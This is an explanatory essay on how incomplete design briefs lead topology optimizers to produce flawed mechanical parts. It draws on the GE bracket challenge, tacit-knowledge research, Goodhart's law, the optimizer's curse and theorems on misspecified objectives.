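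People designed the entries to meet this published score. *SimJEB* (Whalen, Beyene and Mueller, 2021) describes them as hand-designed by 320 people from 56 countries. Many designers started from topology optimization, according to *GE Jet Engine Bracket Challenge* (Morgan, Levatti and colleagues, 2014), but the contest is still better evidence of how people respond to an incomplete brief than of how engineers judge designs produced by software.

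Morgan and colleagues also ran SIMP on the contest's design space and loads. The raw result had about 8% of the original bracket's mass, but its stresses near the pin and the rear bolts were well above the elastic limit. One contestant's bracket that closely followed the same layout met all the load conditions at 29% of the original mass. Morgan and colleagues also found a likely problem in one of the ten finalists. The bracket had hollow legs, with openings to let the powder out, but the inside of one leg sloped so gently that it might need supports during printing. Nobody could remove those supports afterwards, so they would add weight and change the stresses.

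The contest drew nearly 700 entries. GE (2013) had asked for a 30% weight reduction, but the winner, the Indonesian engineer M Arie Kurniawan, cut the weight by 84%, from 2,033 grams to 327, with a bracket based on an H-beam. GE printed the ten finalists and pulled each one in a testing machine. One failed, and the other nine went on to the twisting test. All ten had passed in simulation, so the simulated and physical results differed even under the loads GE had specified. Under the rules, judges would also consider suitability for production and long-term durability, but GE's announcement of the winner describes only the strength tests.

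No published account appears to show that any entry went into production. GrabCAD's chief executive said in GE's announcement that engineers wanted to design something that "may make it into production". But the abstract of the paper *The GE Aircraft Engine Bracket Challenge* describes the contest as an experiment in gathering design ideas from outside the company.

GE named the GEnx as an example of the engines that crews move with the bracket. Five years later, GE Aerospace's *Readying the first additive manufactured part for the GEnx engines* (2018) reported that the US aviation regulator had approved a different bracket, which helps mechanics open the doors around the engine's fan. This was the first printed part on the GEnx, so no printed contest entry can have been in production for that engine before then. The approved bracket was 10% lighter than the milled one it replaced. This cannot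 be compared directly with Kurniawan's 84%, because the brackets do different jobs and the older versions may have had very different amounts of spare metal.

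## Why are these requirements not written down at the start?

GE's engineers almost certainly knew that a bracket for lifting jet engines needs a safety margin, yet their contest brief did not specify one. Carelessness causes some omissions like this, but careful people make them too. A requirement may seem too obvious to state, or the person who knows about it may not be the one writing the brief. People may recognize it only when a design violates it. Perhaps nobody knows how to measure it, or the people concerned disagree about it. Several of these causes can contribute to one omission, and fixing one may not fix the others.

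### Too obvious to state

Gervasi, Gacitua and colleagues point out in *Unpacking tacit knowledge for requirements engineering* that people can communicate without tedious detail by leaving things unsaid, as long as they share an understanding of what they leave out. Someone who asks a colleague for a bracket doesn't add that the bolt holes must stay open. An optimizer lacks that shared understanding, so McClelland has to tell Fusion 360 to keep the holes open by filling each one with an obstacle.

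These requirements are hard to write down at the start because it is hard to think of the questions that would reveal them. If someone asked the pump bracket's owner whether a mechanic should be able to reach the bolts, the owner would say yes at once.

GE's missing safety factor is a less simple case. Two engineers may both take a margin for granted but assume different factors, such as 1.5 and 3. For a strut in plain tension, a factor of 3 requires twice as much metal as a factor of 1.5. Because neither engineer mentions the margin, they don't find out that they would build different parts. The contestants did ask about the safety factor, probably because they were outsiders who had to choose a number.

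### Someone else knows

The person who designs a part often does not know how the factory will make it. Doellken, Zimmerer and Matthiesen (2020), in *Challenges Faced by Design Engineers When Considering Manufacturing in Design*, interviewed 15 engineers at seven German companies about parts bent from sheet metal. Thirteen called manufacturing optimization extremely relevant to their everyday work, but ten did not know which tools, dies and machines the manufacturing department used for their parts.

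For example, they left the order of the bends to the factory. An edge bent too early can hit the machine during a later bend, and the order also affects whether the finished part meets its tolerances, the permitted deviations from its stated dimensions. Software can simulate the sequence, but the interviewees said only manufacturing staff had it, because of the cost. Designers avoided the problem by drawing two simple parts to weld together, even where one cleverly bent part would have needed fewer steps.

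Each department also waited for the other. Designers expected factory staff to suggest ways of saving parts and steps, while factory staff improved the concept they received without questioning it. Doellken and colleagues stopped interviewing when the answers began to repeat, but their interviews covered only one process in one country.

In requirements engineering, the study of how to find out what a system must do, an "unknown known" is something that one person knows and another doesn't. *Unknown knowns* (2011) lists four reasons a customer may not share such knowledge. They may keep it back for personal advantage, not realize it is valuable, try to explain it and fail, or not know they have it. A direct question can help if the customer didn't think a fact mattered, but it is less likely to help if they are hiding the fact or cannot express it.

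### Knowledge that people cannot put into words

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people use but have not put into words, and sometimes cannot. The term comes from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi. In *The Tacit Dimension*, he starts from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". His example is that we can pick out a familiar face among a thousand without being able to say how.

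Polanyi's explanation was that people rely on many details while they concentrate on the whole that the details make up, and that a detail loses its meaning when they concentrate on it alone. A machinist, for example, may hear that a cut is going badly without separately noticing the pitch or the vibration. A list of sounds to listen for would probably not let a beginner make the same judgement.

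The sociologist Harry Collins thought the term "tacit knowledge" covered too much. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, he divided it into three kinds, which differ in how fully anyone could write them down.

In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, Collins writes that relational tacit knowledge is unspoken "for no deep reason". Someone may be keeping a secret, or an expert may not realize what a newcomer needs to hear. Collins had studied scientists who were learning to build a new type of laser, and much of what they had to learn from other builders was relational tacit knowledge. The order of the bends in a sheet-metal part is another example, if people at the factory know it and nobody has asked them.

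Somatic tacit knowledge is physical skill that people have but can't describe, such as balancing on a bicycle or feeling that a screw thread is about to strip. Collins believes that people could in principle describe this too.

Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community. According to Collins, a machine can do much of a master baker's work, but it cannot judge how much a loaf may vary and still be acceptable. A metalworker makes a similar judgement about how rough a visible weld may look. Collins saw no way to make such knowledge explicit by building gradually on what we know now, though he did not rule out a breakthrough. He wrote before large language models, which have since learned many social conventions from examples. They did so without anyone having to write the conventions down as rules, but a bracket optimizer needs such rules.

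The three usually occur together, and Collins notes that they feel the same to the person trying to learn. So when an expert fails to explain something, an engineer cannot easily tell whether the expert cannot explain it or nobody has asked the right question.

The companies that Edwards and colleagues visited had plenty of unwritten knowledge. The chief technology officer of Inkbit, a 3D-printing company, said that the firm usually documents standard knowledge but that much of the "craftier knowledge" is in employees' heads. An engineer at a defence robotics company described fabricators' hard-to-codify sense of how parts will fit together and how to machine them. Experts also learn when to bend the rules, which procedures rarely record.

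Sometimes the people who knew the requirements have left. The head of Alloy Specialties, which machines aerospace parts, put the average age of employees in small manufacturing shops at about 55 and expected a wave of retirements. Some companies interview senior staff before they leave, but interviews may miss things that people do without thinking. *Knowns and unknowns* describes more than 80 hours of observing expert users at the maritime company DNV and concludes that observation is costly but uncovers essential information.

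### Recognized only when a design violates it

Dorst and Cross (2001), in *Creativity in the design process*, gave nine experienced industrial designers two and a half hours to design a litter system for a new Dutch train, and asked them to think aloud. After 26 minutes, one of them considered replacing the bins with a hole in the floor. The designer then remembered that the train's toilets also dealt with waste, asked how they worked, and learned that they were holes that opened onto the track. Shocked, the designer adopted the new goal of changing the toilets as well, and began to sketch a container that would suck in and compress the litter. Five judges later gave this designer's concept the highest creativity score of the nine.

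The designer found the objection to dumping waste on the track only by considering a design that did so. Dorst and Cross conclude that creative designers develop the problem and the solution together, rather than settling the problem first, and that a half-formed solution changes their view of the problem. Cross adds in *Design Cognition* that many criteria may be undefined at the start of a project, and that everyone involved may know the goals will change.

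Rittel and Webber (1973), in *Dilemmas in a general theory of planning*, made the stronger claim that nobody can fully describe a social policy problem such as poverty in advance, because the information a planner needs depends on which solution the planner is considering. A complete description would require listing every possible solution. They called such problems "wicked" and regarded most engineering problems as tame by comparison.

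Designing a bracket is a tamer problem than reducing poverty, since an engineer can define the bracket's stiffness and mass, but the same difficulty appears on a small scale. Engineers have no reason to ask whether a strut may pass in front of a valve handle until a design puts one there. Someone modifying last year's bracket will rarely raise that question. An optimizer can put a strut almost anywhere, so its designs raise many questions that nobody has had to answer before.

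People can discover some of these requirements by imagining a product in use. Kruger and Cross (2006), in *Solution driven versus problem driven design*, analysed the same nine sessions and describe how a designer might picture sitting on the train and reaching across other passengers to the bin. This kind of thinking accounted for 15% and 17% of two designers' recorded statements, but 3% or less for the other seven.

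It can be hard to tell whether a requirement was missing or is new. The railway already ran trains whose toilets emptied onto the track, so it had evidently tolerated the practice. The designer may have discovered something the railway wanted or may have added a personal preference. The designer asked to talk to the railway, which was a sensible way to find out. An engineer whose client dislikes a finished bracket faces the same doubt, and a client who has changed their mind should perhaps pay for the redesign.

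### Nobody can measure it

One of the designers interviewed by Saadi and Yang wanted parts to look robust, but no standard formula calculates how robust a part looks. A panel could rate pictures of brackets, but the ratings would depend on its members. SIMP also needs a sensitivity for every element after every update, which no panel could supply.

Cost is a harder case because it can be measured, but only too late. Eight of the 15 engineers in the study by Doellken and colleagues named cost-effectiveness as a major requirement, and 11 said assessing the cost of a design was a major problem. They learned the cost only after the manufacturing department had calculated it. Four said their own estimates mostly covered only the price of the material.

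Using mass as a stand-in for cost is risky in a design brief, because the optimizer may save a little metal by producing a shape that takes hours longer to machine.

### The people concerned disagree

Some of the designers in the train experiment began by deciding whether the interests of the manufacturer, the railway, the passengers or the cleaners should come first, which their assignment had not specified. Rittel and Webber went further, writing that in a pluralistic society "there is nothing like the undisputable public good", and that it makes no sense to talk of optimal solutions to social problems without severe qualifications.

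Mechanical parts involve smaller conflicts of this sort. General Motors' single-piece seat-belt bracket may be better for the factory, which has less to assemble, than for whoever pays for repairs. To add a repair requirement, whoever writes the brief would have to decide how much extra weight and cost easier repairs are worth. Leaving the question out postpones the disagreement, but if the brief mentions only weight and strength, the optimizer gives repair no value.

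Some disagreements are about facts. If two engineers disagree over whether anyone will ever step on a bracket, checking old brackets for dents could settle it. Other disagreements are about priorities, such as how much extra fuel an airline should burn to spare its mechanics an awkward job, and no inspection can settle those. Most real disagreements involve both, so it makes sense to collect the facts before negotiating.

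### Requirements inherited from earlier parts

People who design by hand also receive incomplete briefs, but they seldom start from scratch. Thirteen of the engineers interviewed by Doellken and colleagues took dimensions such as the minimum length of a bent edge from company guidelines, and 11 said the guidelines drew on earlier designs. The guidelines gave the values but not the reasons for them.

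A value in a design can be useful even if nobody knows the reason for it. For example, a mechanic might complain that there is no room for a wrench beside the bolts of a pump bracket, and the designer might widen the gap to 30 millimetres. If later designers copy the drawing, every new bracket will have room for the wrench, even after the mechanic and the designer have retired. Sigmund's program starts with a uniform grey rectangle, which has no gap to copy.

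Experience helps in a similar way. The professionals in the train experiment seemed to compare the assignment with a default project, meaning their expectations of what such a job normally involves, and then looked for surprises. Students given the same assignment tried to absorb all the information instead. A designer with a default project can notice when something most briefs include is missing.

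Sutcliffe and Sawyer (2013) contrast "green-field" domains, where few solutions exist, with "brown-field" ones, where people can draw on existing products and lists of requirements. Bracket design is clearly a brown-field domain, but an engineer who gives an optimizer only the loads and the available space treats it as a green-field one.

This explanation fits the interviews well, but nobody appears to have tested it directly, for example by giving one group of designers an old part and another group only the written brief.

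Copying also preserves mistakes. An engineer at a large firm told Edwards and colleagues that an AI system probably shouldn't learn from experts' past designs, because one of the firm's best designers "was making a lot of stuff up". Old parts may reflect a rushed decision or the limits of old software. Without a recorded reason, an engineer cannot tell whether the 30-millimetre gap is for a wrench or for a tool that the factory scrapped years ago. The engineers in the German study struggled to judge changes for this reason. Even finding an old design can take weeks or months at a large company, and often means finding the person who made it, which one engineer called "people archaeology".

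Relying on prior knowledge does not guarantee a better result either. Kruger and Cross classified two of the nine designers as driven mainly by what they already knew. The judges scored these two designers' concepts 4.6 and 5.6 out of ten overall, close to the group average of 5.0, though two designers are too few to support a general conclusion.

An engineer can pass some of these inherited requirements on to an optimizer. When Airbus printed titanium parts in the same shape as the old forgings, it kept whatever clearances and clamping surfaces the forgings had, but gave up any weight a new shape might have saved. A less drastic option is to mark the old part's gaps in the brief as spaces the optimizer must leave empty, though the engineer still has to guess which gaps matter.

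### Briefs as incomplete contracts

Economists and lawyers have long studied a similar problem in contracts. Contracts have gaps because the parties cannot foresee everything, writing down every possibility would cost too much, and a court could not verify some of the things the parties care about. In 2018, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield compared such contracts with the objectives people give to AI systems.

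Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's main point was that incomplete contracts work as well as they do because institutions outside the contract, such as law and culture, supply implied terms. In one of their examples, a robot rewarded only for carrying boxes across a room may knock over a vase in its path. A human worker whose contract mentions only boxes will walk around the vase, because the worker knows what the employer would want and what might happen if the vase broke. They proposed research on AI that could connect its instructions to these institutions, as people do.

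The comparison applies to engineering briefs. Someone who orders 100 brackets from a machine shop may specify only the drawing, the price and the delivery date. In the United States, sales law normally adds that goods from a professional seller must be fit for their ordinary purpose. By custom, a good machinist who sees that no wrench will fit will also call the customer before cutting any metal. The shop wants to be paid and to get the next order. An optimizer has no such incentive, and it will use any space the brief does not forbid.

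The analogy is weaker in other respects. Courts usually step in after something has gone wrong, whereas a design review can catch a bad bracket before anyone makes it. Implied terms also depend on a shared history, which a printed cabin wall lacks, so custom helps least with the most unfamiliar shapes. People sometimes fill gaps badly, too. Contractors exploit loopholes, and two trades may have different customs.

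A topology optimizer can't use a norm until someone translates it into a load, a limit or a region of the design space. Engineering standards and company guidelines already provide part of that translation, which raises the question of whether people could simply write down the rest.

### Would a long enough checklist do?

There is a good case for checklists. McClelland's guide, for example, turns lessons from experience with washers, cutters and heaters into instructions for newcomers. For a familiar type of part, a good list would probably catch most of the embarrassing omissions, although how much it helps depends on why a requirement is missing.

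| Why the requirement is missing | What a checklist can do | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| It seemed too obvious | Raise the question | Choosing the value, such as a safety factor of 1.5 or 3 |
| Someone else knows it | Name the person to ask | Knowledge that the person cannot express or has taken into retirement |
| People recognize it only in a design that violates it | Prompt people to imagine use and repair | Questions that depend on where the optimizer puts material |
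| Nobody can measure it | Reserve it for a human reviewer | Giving the optimizer a score to work with |
| People disagree about it | Show whom to consult | Deciding whose wishes take priority |

Requirements that are written down can still be left out of the optimization. In the study by Endress and colleagues, designers left nearly half the items on their written lists out of the problem they optimized. Longer lists also take more time, and engineers may stop reading carefully if most of the items are irrelevant to their part.

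Lists go out of date as well. A NASA engineer asked Edwards and colleagues what would happen to recorded knowledge when a new adhesive came along. Someone would have to notice that the old advice no longer applied, and the expert who gave it might have left.

Checklists can still help. Collins thinks that people can make relational knowledge explicit "at least a bit at a time", and a company does this when it adds a line to its checklist each time someone rejects a design. The list will be most useful to a company that makes many similar brackets, because a company making the first part of its kind will have few earlier rejections to learn from.

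## What happens in theory when part of the objective is missing?

Even a long checklist leaves something out. In *Of myths and moonshine*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) wrote that when a system optimizes a function of many variables but its objective depends on only some of them, it will often push the others to extreme values. If people care about one of those variables, they may find the solution highly undesirable. In Russell's words, "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". The unused corner of Sigmund's bracket fits this description.

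The economist George Stigler got the same kind of result in 1945, when he looked for the cheapest mix of 77 foods that would meet nine nutritional requirements. *Modeling to Generate Alternatives* (Willis and Petraglia, 1987) describes his answer, which included only wheat flour, evaporated milk, cabbage, spinach and dried navy beans. Two years later, George Dantzig and a colleague solved the problem by linear programming and again got five foods, with beef liver in place of the milk.

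The short menu follows from the mathematics. When the cost and the requirements are all straight-line functions, a cheapest solution lies at a corner of the permitted region, and with nine requirements a corner contains at most nine foods. Stigler's problem included nothing about taste or variety. Willis and Petraglia add that such an omission can defeat even the stated goal, because people don't get the nutrients from school or prison food they throw away.

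Leaving a variable out of the objective does not by itself cause an optimizer to change it. If a bracket's colour affects neither its stiffness nor its weight, the colour can stay as it is. An omitted variable goes to an extreme when it and the score draw on the same limited resource, such as material, space or money.

### Trading what the score ignores for what it counts

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved a theorem about this competition in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. They imagine a person who cares about L attributes of the world and gives a robot a score that includes only J of them, where J is less than L. They had AI systems in mind, but their robot is just an optimizer, so the argument also applies to a program that designs brackets.

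They assume that the person always prefers more of every attribute, and that the score rises with every attribute it includes. The attributes share limited resources, so a state s is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C increases with every attribute. Each attribute also has a minimum value. Finally, they assume that the optimizer continues until it reaches the best possible score or gets arbitrarily close to it.

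Their first theorem is that if the optimizer settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the score is at its minimum. Suppose the final design of a bracket still had more room for inspection than the minimum. The optimizer could remove a little of that room, use the freed allowance to add stiffness, and get a higher score, so the design wasn't final. This argument doesn't depend on which algorithm does the optimizing. It also doesn't prove that the result is bad, because the person may have cared very little about inspection.

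A small example shows when the trade becomes harmful. Suppose a designer has a budget of 1 to spend on stiffness, s, and access for inspection, m. The true value of the bracket is √s + √m, so adding more of either brings less and less extra value. The brief mentions only stiffness, so the score is √s. The first design has s = m = 0.36 and leaves 0.28 of the budget unspent.

| Stage | Stiffness s | Access m | Score √s | True value √s + √m |
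|---|---|---|---|---|
| First design | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 1.20 |
| Unspent budget goes to stiffness | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.80 | 1.40 |
| Access cut to 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 1.26 |
| Access cut to 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.97 | 1.20 |
| No access left | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Optimization helps at first. Once the optimizer has used up the slack, the bracket is worth 1.40, barely less than the best possible 1.41, which comes from an equal split. After that, every gain in stiffness reduces access. When access falls to 0.05, the bracket is worth no more than the first design, and with no access it is worth less. The last step is the most wasteful, since it adds 0.03 to the stiffness term and removes 0.22 from the access term. The score rises throughout, so it doesn't show when the bracket's worth begins to fall.

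Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell locate that point using sensitivity, their term for the extra value an attribute yields per unit of the allowance. Here it is 1/(2√s) for stiffness and 1/(2√m) for access. When the slack runs out, sensitivity is 0.63 for stiffness and 0.83 for access, so the next bit of the allowance would add more value if it went to access. They prove that a person can guarantee steady improvement by repeatedly revising the score to cover the attributes with the highest sensitivities, as long as the optimizer doesn't move far between revisions.

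That guarantee also requires what they call an efficient optimizer, which gives up an omitted attribute only when it gains something in return. The example assumes this too, because its optimizer uses up the slack before it reduces access. A wasteful optimizer could destroy a lot of access for a trivial gain in stiffness, and the only way to be safe in the worst case is to switch it off immediately. Sigmund's program always fills exactly 40% of the space, so it never has unused material, but it starts from an even grey that gives little stiffness for its weight. It therefore also has plenty of waste to remove before it must give up something valuable for more stiffness.

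### How large can the loss be?

In the example, the bracket's value cannot fall below 1.0, because access cannot fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem shows that the loss has no such limit when, for every level of value u, the possible states worth at least u form a compact set. Loosely, any large enough change, in any direction, is either impossible or reduces value. Sufficiently strong diminishing returns are one way to meet this condition.

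If the condition holds, fully optimizing any incomplete score leaves the person with a value of u or less, however low u is, provided that at least one omitted attribute has a low enough minimum.

The proof starts with the set of possible states worth at least u. This set is compact, so one of its states has the highest score, P. Reducing an omitted attribute in that state frees resources to increase one that the score counts. The new state is possible if the floor is low enough, and it scores more than P. An optimizer that pursues the best possible score must therefore eventually pass P. No state worth at least u scores above P, so by then the value has dropped below u. Conversely, without compactness, there is some incomplete score that an optimizer can pursue to the end without such a loss.

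Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, all of which compete for users' limited attention. The researchers tried every pair of these goals as the score, and each pair eventually left the designers worse off than at the start.

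Experiments on AI training show the same rise and fall. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) optimized language models against an imperfect learned score. Their performance on a more trusted score first improved and then declined.

Some of the theorem's assumptions fit brackets better than others. Material and space are limited, so stiffness and access compete. But extra access adds no value once a wrench and an inspection probe fit comfortably, and access can't fall below zero. The loss is therefore limited to what follows from a bracket that can't be inspected. That may be one rejected part or, if nobody notices the problem, a crack that grows until the bracket breaks. The theorem is thus a better guide to which way an optimizer will push than to how much an engineer could lose.

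### Why the winner disappoints

A chosen design can fall short of its estimated value even if the brief is complete. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that when we pick the option with the highest estimated value, it turns out worse than estimated on average.

Suppose several brackets are equally strong, and the simulation misjudges each one's strength by a random amount, without any general tendency to guess high or low. The bracket that comes out on top probably owes its place to an error in its favour. If f is the probability density of a single error and F its cumulative distribution, the average error of the winner among n candidates is

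E(n) = ∫ v · n F(v)ⁿ⁻¹ f(v) dv

For independent, normally distributed errors, this comes to 0.56 standard deviations with two candidates, 0.85 with three, 1.54 with 10 and about 2.5 with 100. If the simulation has a standard error of 5%, the apparent best of 10 brackets is on average nearly 8% weaker than predicted, and the apparent best of 100 about 12.5% weaker.

The brackets don't have to be equally strong. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a two-step proof. Let V* and μ* be the estimated and true values of the chosen bracket, and V′ and μ′ those of the bracket that is really the best. Then

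V* − μ* ≥ V* − μ′ ≥ V′ − μ′

The first step holds because no bracket is truly better than the best one, and the second because the chosen bracket has the highest estimate. The last expression is the error in the best bracket's estimate. Which bracket is best doesn't depend on the estimates, so this error averages zero, and the chosen bracket's error must average zero or more.

Real differences between candidates make the effect smaller. When the true strengths of three brackets are one standard deviation apart, the winner is overrated by 0.54 standard deviations, but when they are three apart, it is overrated by only 0.07. These figures come from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction. They originally reported 0.22 for the first case because of an error in their simulation.

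Errors that all the candidates share also matter less. If a program's value for the strength of aluminium is 5% too high, it overrates every candidate alike, and choosing among them doesn't add to the error. A generative design study evaluates all its candidates with one program and one set of assumptions, so their errors are probably far from independent, and the figure for 100 candidates is probably too pessimistic. The GE finalist that passed in simulation but failed in the testing machine may be a mild case of the curse.

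Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat a high estimate with some scepticism and pull it back towards what similar designs have achieved. With normal distributions the adjusted estimate is

μ₀ + (V − μ₀) · τ²/(τ² + σ²)

where μ₀ is the average strength of such brackets, τ measures how much their true strengths vary, and σ is the standard error of the simulation. If τ and σ are equal, an engineer should believe only half of the apparent advantage over the average. Ben-Haim asks where the necessary probabilities are supposed to come from. A company that has tested many similar brackets could estimate them from its records, but an unfamiliar branching shape has no such history.

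The curse is a different problem from a missing goal. When the candidates are equally strong, the apparent winner is as good as any other, and comparing 100 candidates instead of 10 only inflates its predicted strength. In the stiffness and access example, further optimization makes the bracket itself worse. A larger safety factor can compensate for overestimated strength, but not for a lack of room for an inspector.

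### Two forms of Goodhart's law

People often call both effects Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once officials used them for control. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) credits Strathern with the more familiar generalization that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

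In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four mechanisms. The optimizer's curse is an example of the mechanism they call regressional. If a measure equals the goal plus random noise, selecting for high values of the measure also selects for high noise. They consider this unavoidable with any inexact measure.

A missing requirement fits best under their extremal kind, in which optimization reaches unusual cases where the old relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. One cause they give is that somebody simplified the measure based on observations of ordinary cases. Among brackets designed by people, stiffness for a given weight may be a decent guide to overall quality, because nearly all of them leave room for a wrench. An optimizer can produce a bracket that doesn't, and stiffness for weight is then a poor guide to its quality. The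 match is not exact, because Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem applies even if the score was never a good guide.

The causal kind arises when somebody changes the measure without affecting whatever made it informative. If mechanics label every bracket they inspect, labelled brackets may crack less often, but putting labels on uninspected brackets will not prevent cracks. The adversarial kind requires another party with its own goals. SIMP has no goals of its own, but the people who entered GE's contest wanted to win.

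*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the regressional kind doesn't seem to be what the original law was about, and that any definition that includes it must be very broad. The objection seems to have some force, since the kinds differ in how easily they can be remedied. *Embedded Agency* (2019) regards the regressional kind as the easiest to correct, because a Bayesian adjustment like Smith and Winkler's deals with it. The extremal kind is harder to anticipate because it involves a sharp change in behaviour. An engineer can estimate the noise in a simulation from past tests, but can't use past tests of conventional brackets to anticipate struts in front of bolts.

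Noise can also do harm if a few of the errors are enormous. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the model M = G + ξ, in which the measure M is the goal G plus an error ξ. With normally distributed errors, the effect is very weak. But if the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, higher scores go with worse results among the highest-scoring options. Checkerboards probably produce errors of this sort, since the simulation is badly wrong about only a few shapes.

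### Better designs among the rejected ones

Planners often try to avoid an incomplete objective by scoring plans on several goals. They then keep only the "noninferior" plans, those that no other plan beats on one goal without doing worse on another. This doesn't help if the scoring still omits a goal that matters. Suppose one bracket weighs 1.00 kilogram and sags 1.00 millimetre, while another weighs 1.03 kilograms, sags 1.03 millimetres and leaves space for a wrench. A planner who scores only weight and stiffness would discard the second bracket because the first is better on both, even though a mechanic would choose the second.

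Brill (1979), in *The Use of Optimization Models in Public-Sector Planning*, made this point about public works, arguing that omitted elements may place the best plan among those that a multiobjective model ranks as inferior. Two years later, Chang, Brill and Hopkins (1981), in *Methods for Generating Alternative Solutions to Water Resources Planning Problems*, went a little further, writing that the best solution "may well be" in the inferior region because a model usually lacks at least one objective. The argument is plausible, but it isn't based on a count of actual plans. It holds in the stiffness and access example, where the score ranks every other division of the budget below s = 1, including the equal split, which is the best.

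*An Optimal Solution is Not Enough* (Viens, Skolfield and colleagues, 2025) gives a constructed example in which giving up a little of the stated goal greatly improves an unstated one. The stated goal is to make x₁ as large as possible, and the unstated goal is to make x₂ large. The permitted points form a triangle with corners at (1, 100), (99, 100) and (100, 1). The optimizer picks (100, 1). Accepting a 1% lower x₁ would allow the point (99, 100), where x₂ is 100 times as large.

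If the middle corner moves slightly, from (99, 100) to (100, 100), all points on one side of the triangle have the same x₁. The solver then returns one of them arbitrarily, and it may be the best or the worst for the unstated goal.

Viens and colleagues chose these numbers to make the point, but real optima can be nearly as flat. *Modeling all alternative solutions for highly renewable energy systems* (2020) found that very different energy systems had almost the same total cost, so a small flaw in the model could greatly change its recommendation. Mechanical parts vary. Yamada and Noguchi's ban on sealed cavities changed a whole layout but barely reduced its stiffness, while requiring a cantilever to be milled from a single direction made it much less stiff. An engineer can't tell which case applies from the optimum alone. Brill wanted planners to use their models to generate varied alternatives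 for people to judge, instead of a single answer.

### When an omission does no harm

An incomplete brief does not always lead to a bad part. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) proves that for even a tiny mismatch between proxy and goal, some proxy leads to catastrophic results. But it describes the proxy constructed in the proof as not particularly natural, and predicts that the most natural proxies will do well if held to a strong enough standard.

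An omitted goal is safe as long as it improves along with the score. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that all attributes compete, but some attributes of a mechanical part don't. Stiffening a bracket without adding mass generally raises the frequency at which it vibrates, keeping that frequency above the slower vibrations of many machines, even if the brief never mentions vibration. Airbus's safety collars may be another case, if their lower weight made them easier to handle. But the omitted goal may stop improving with the score, since a part that keeps getting lighter eventually has struts thin enough to fail by fatigue or bend when someone drops it.

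Hard limits can protect an omitted goal even when it competes with the score. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the optimizer has to leave all the omitted attributes unchanged, then with a suitable score every gain in the score is an equal gain in true value. In the example, holding access at 0.36 makes the optimizer stop at s = 0.64, where the bracket is worth 1.40. The preserves and obstacles in McClelland's guide are limits of this kind. An engineer who reserves space for a wrench needs to know that the space matters, but not how many newtons per millimetre it is worth.

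The limit can be useful even if it is inaccurate. Reserving 0.9 of the budget for access is far too much, but the bracket is still worth 1.26, compared with 1.0 without any limit. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that it is hard to protect a large and unknown set of attributes. One crude way to try is to mark the gaps in an old part as obstacles.

The remaining safeguard is weak optimization, which in the example means stopping once the slack is gone. Stopping a SIMP run early would not work, because it would leave patches of half-dense metal instead of a moderate design. An engineer can instead weaken the search by adjusting only the thicknesses of a proven layout, which keeps the part close to designs that people have already inspected and repaired.

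Another option is to ask for enough stiffness instead of the most. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a reply to Russell, suggests that extremes are likely when a system maximizes something, but that this might change if variables only have to reach plausible values. Minimizing variance can also be dangerous, though, as the title says. In bracket design, the usual problem is that the engineer fixes the stiffness and then asks for the least mass. The program is then pushing one variable to an extreme again, and it will give up access to save weight just as it did to gain stiffness.

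## When are engineers wrong to refuse?

An optimizer with an incomplete objective may give up something people need, but an engineer's dislike of the result doesn't prove that it has. Engineers may also reject a shape because it is unfamiliar or because a computer produced it, and experience doesn't necessarily correct this. An engineer who accepts a bad bracket finds out if it breaks, but one who rejects a good bracket may never find out, because nobody tests it and the heavier bracket used instead probably works well enough.

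### Choosing drones with and without pictures

*Ceci N'est Pas un Drone* (Xu, Martelaro and McComb, 2025) tested how pictures affect people's choices among AI-generated drones. The participants were 156 students at one US university, 29 of them drone pilots or hobbyists and 127 from an engineering design course. Each person chose the best drone from sets of 2, 8 and 16. In one task, a fire department needed a drone that could hover for a long time, climb fast, carry at least 10 kilograms of equipment and fly steadily in a crosswind. Participants judged every set from 3D renderings alone, from performance figures alone, and from both together.

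The researchers compared designs on four simulated measures with equal weights: hover time, maximum lift, effective lift (maximum lift minus the drone's own weight) and cost. They defined the best design as the one closest to the ideal values and farthest from the worst.

| Designs to choose from | Chose the winner from renderings | From figures | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.6% | 96.9% | 63.8% |
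| 8 | 1.3% | 47.5% | 30.0% |
| 16 | 0.6% | 41.3% | 24.4% |

(These shares work out to 160 answers per question, four more than the number of participants.)

By this measure, people chose worse when they saw a picture as well as the figures. In the two-drone problem, the better drone hovered twice as long as the conventional one, lifted almost twice as much and cost $187 less, but it had propellers above or below the level of its body. Of the 155 people who chose it from the figures, 55 switched to the conventional drone once they could also see the designs.

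Whether they were wrong to switch depends on what the figures left out. Participants were told to consider factors the AI might not have simulated, but the scoring used only simulated ones. None of the figures measured steadiness in a crosswind, which the fire department had asked for. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the renderings may have conveyed something about crosswinds, vibration or ease of servicing. The renderings also showed that the conventional drone had six propellers and the winner had four. A drone with six can often land safely after a motor fails, but one with four usually can't.

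The scoring is also open to dispute because it counts lift almost twice. In the 16-drone problem, the winning drone could lift 241 kilograms and cost $1,584. When people had both figures and pictures, more of them chose a conventional drone that could lift 154 kilograms and cost $806. The winning drone hovered somewhat longer, but a buyer with a 10-kilogram load could sensibly choose the cheaper one.

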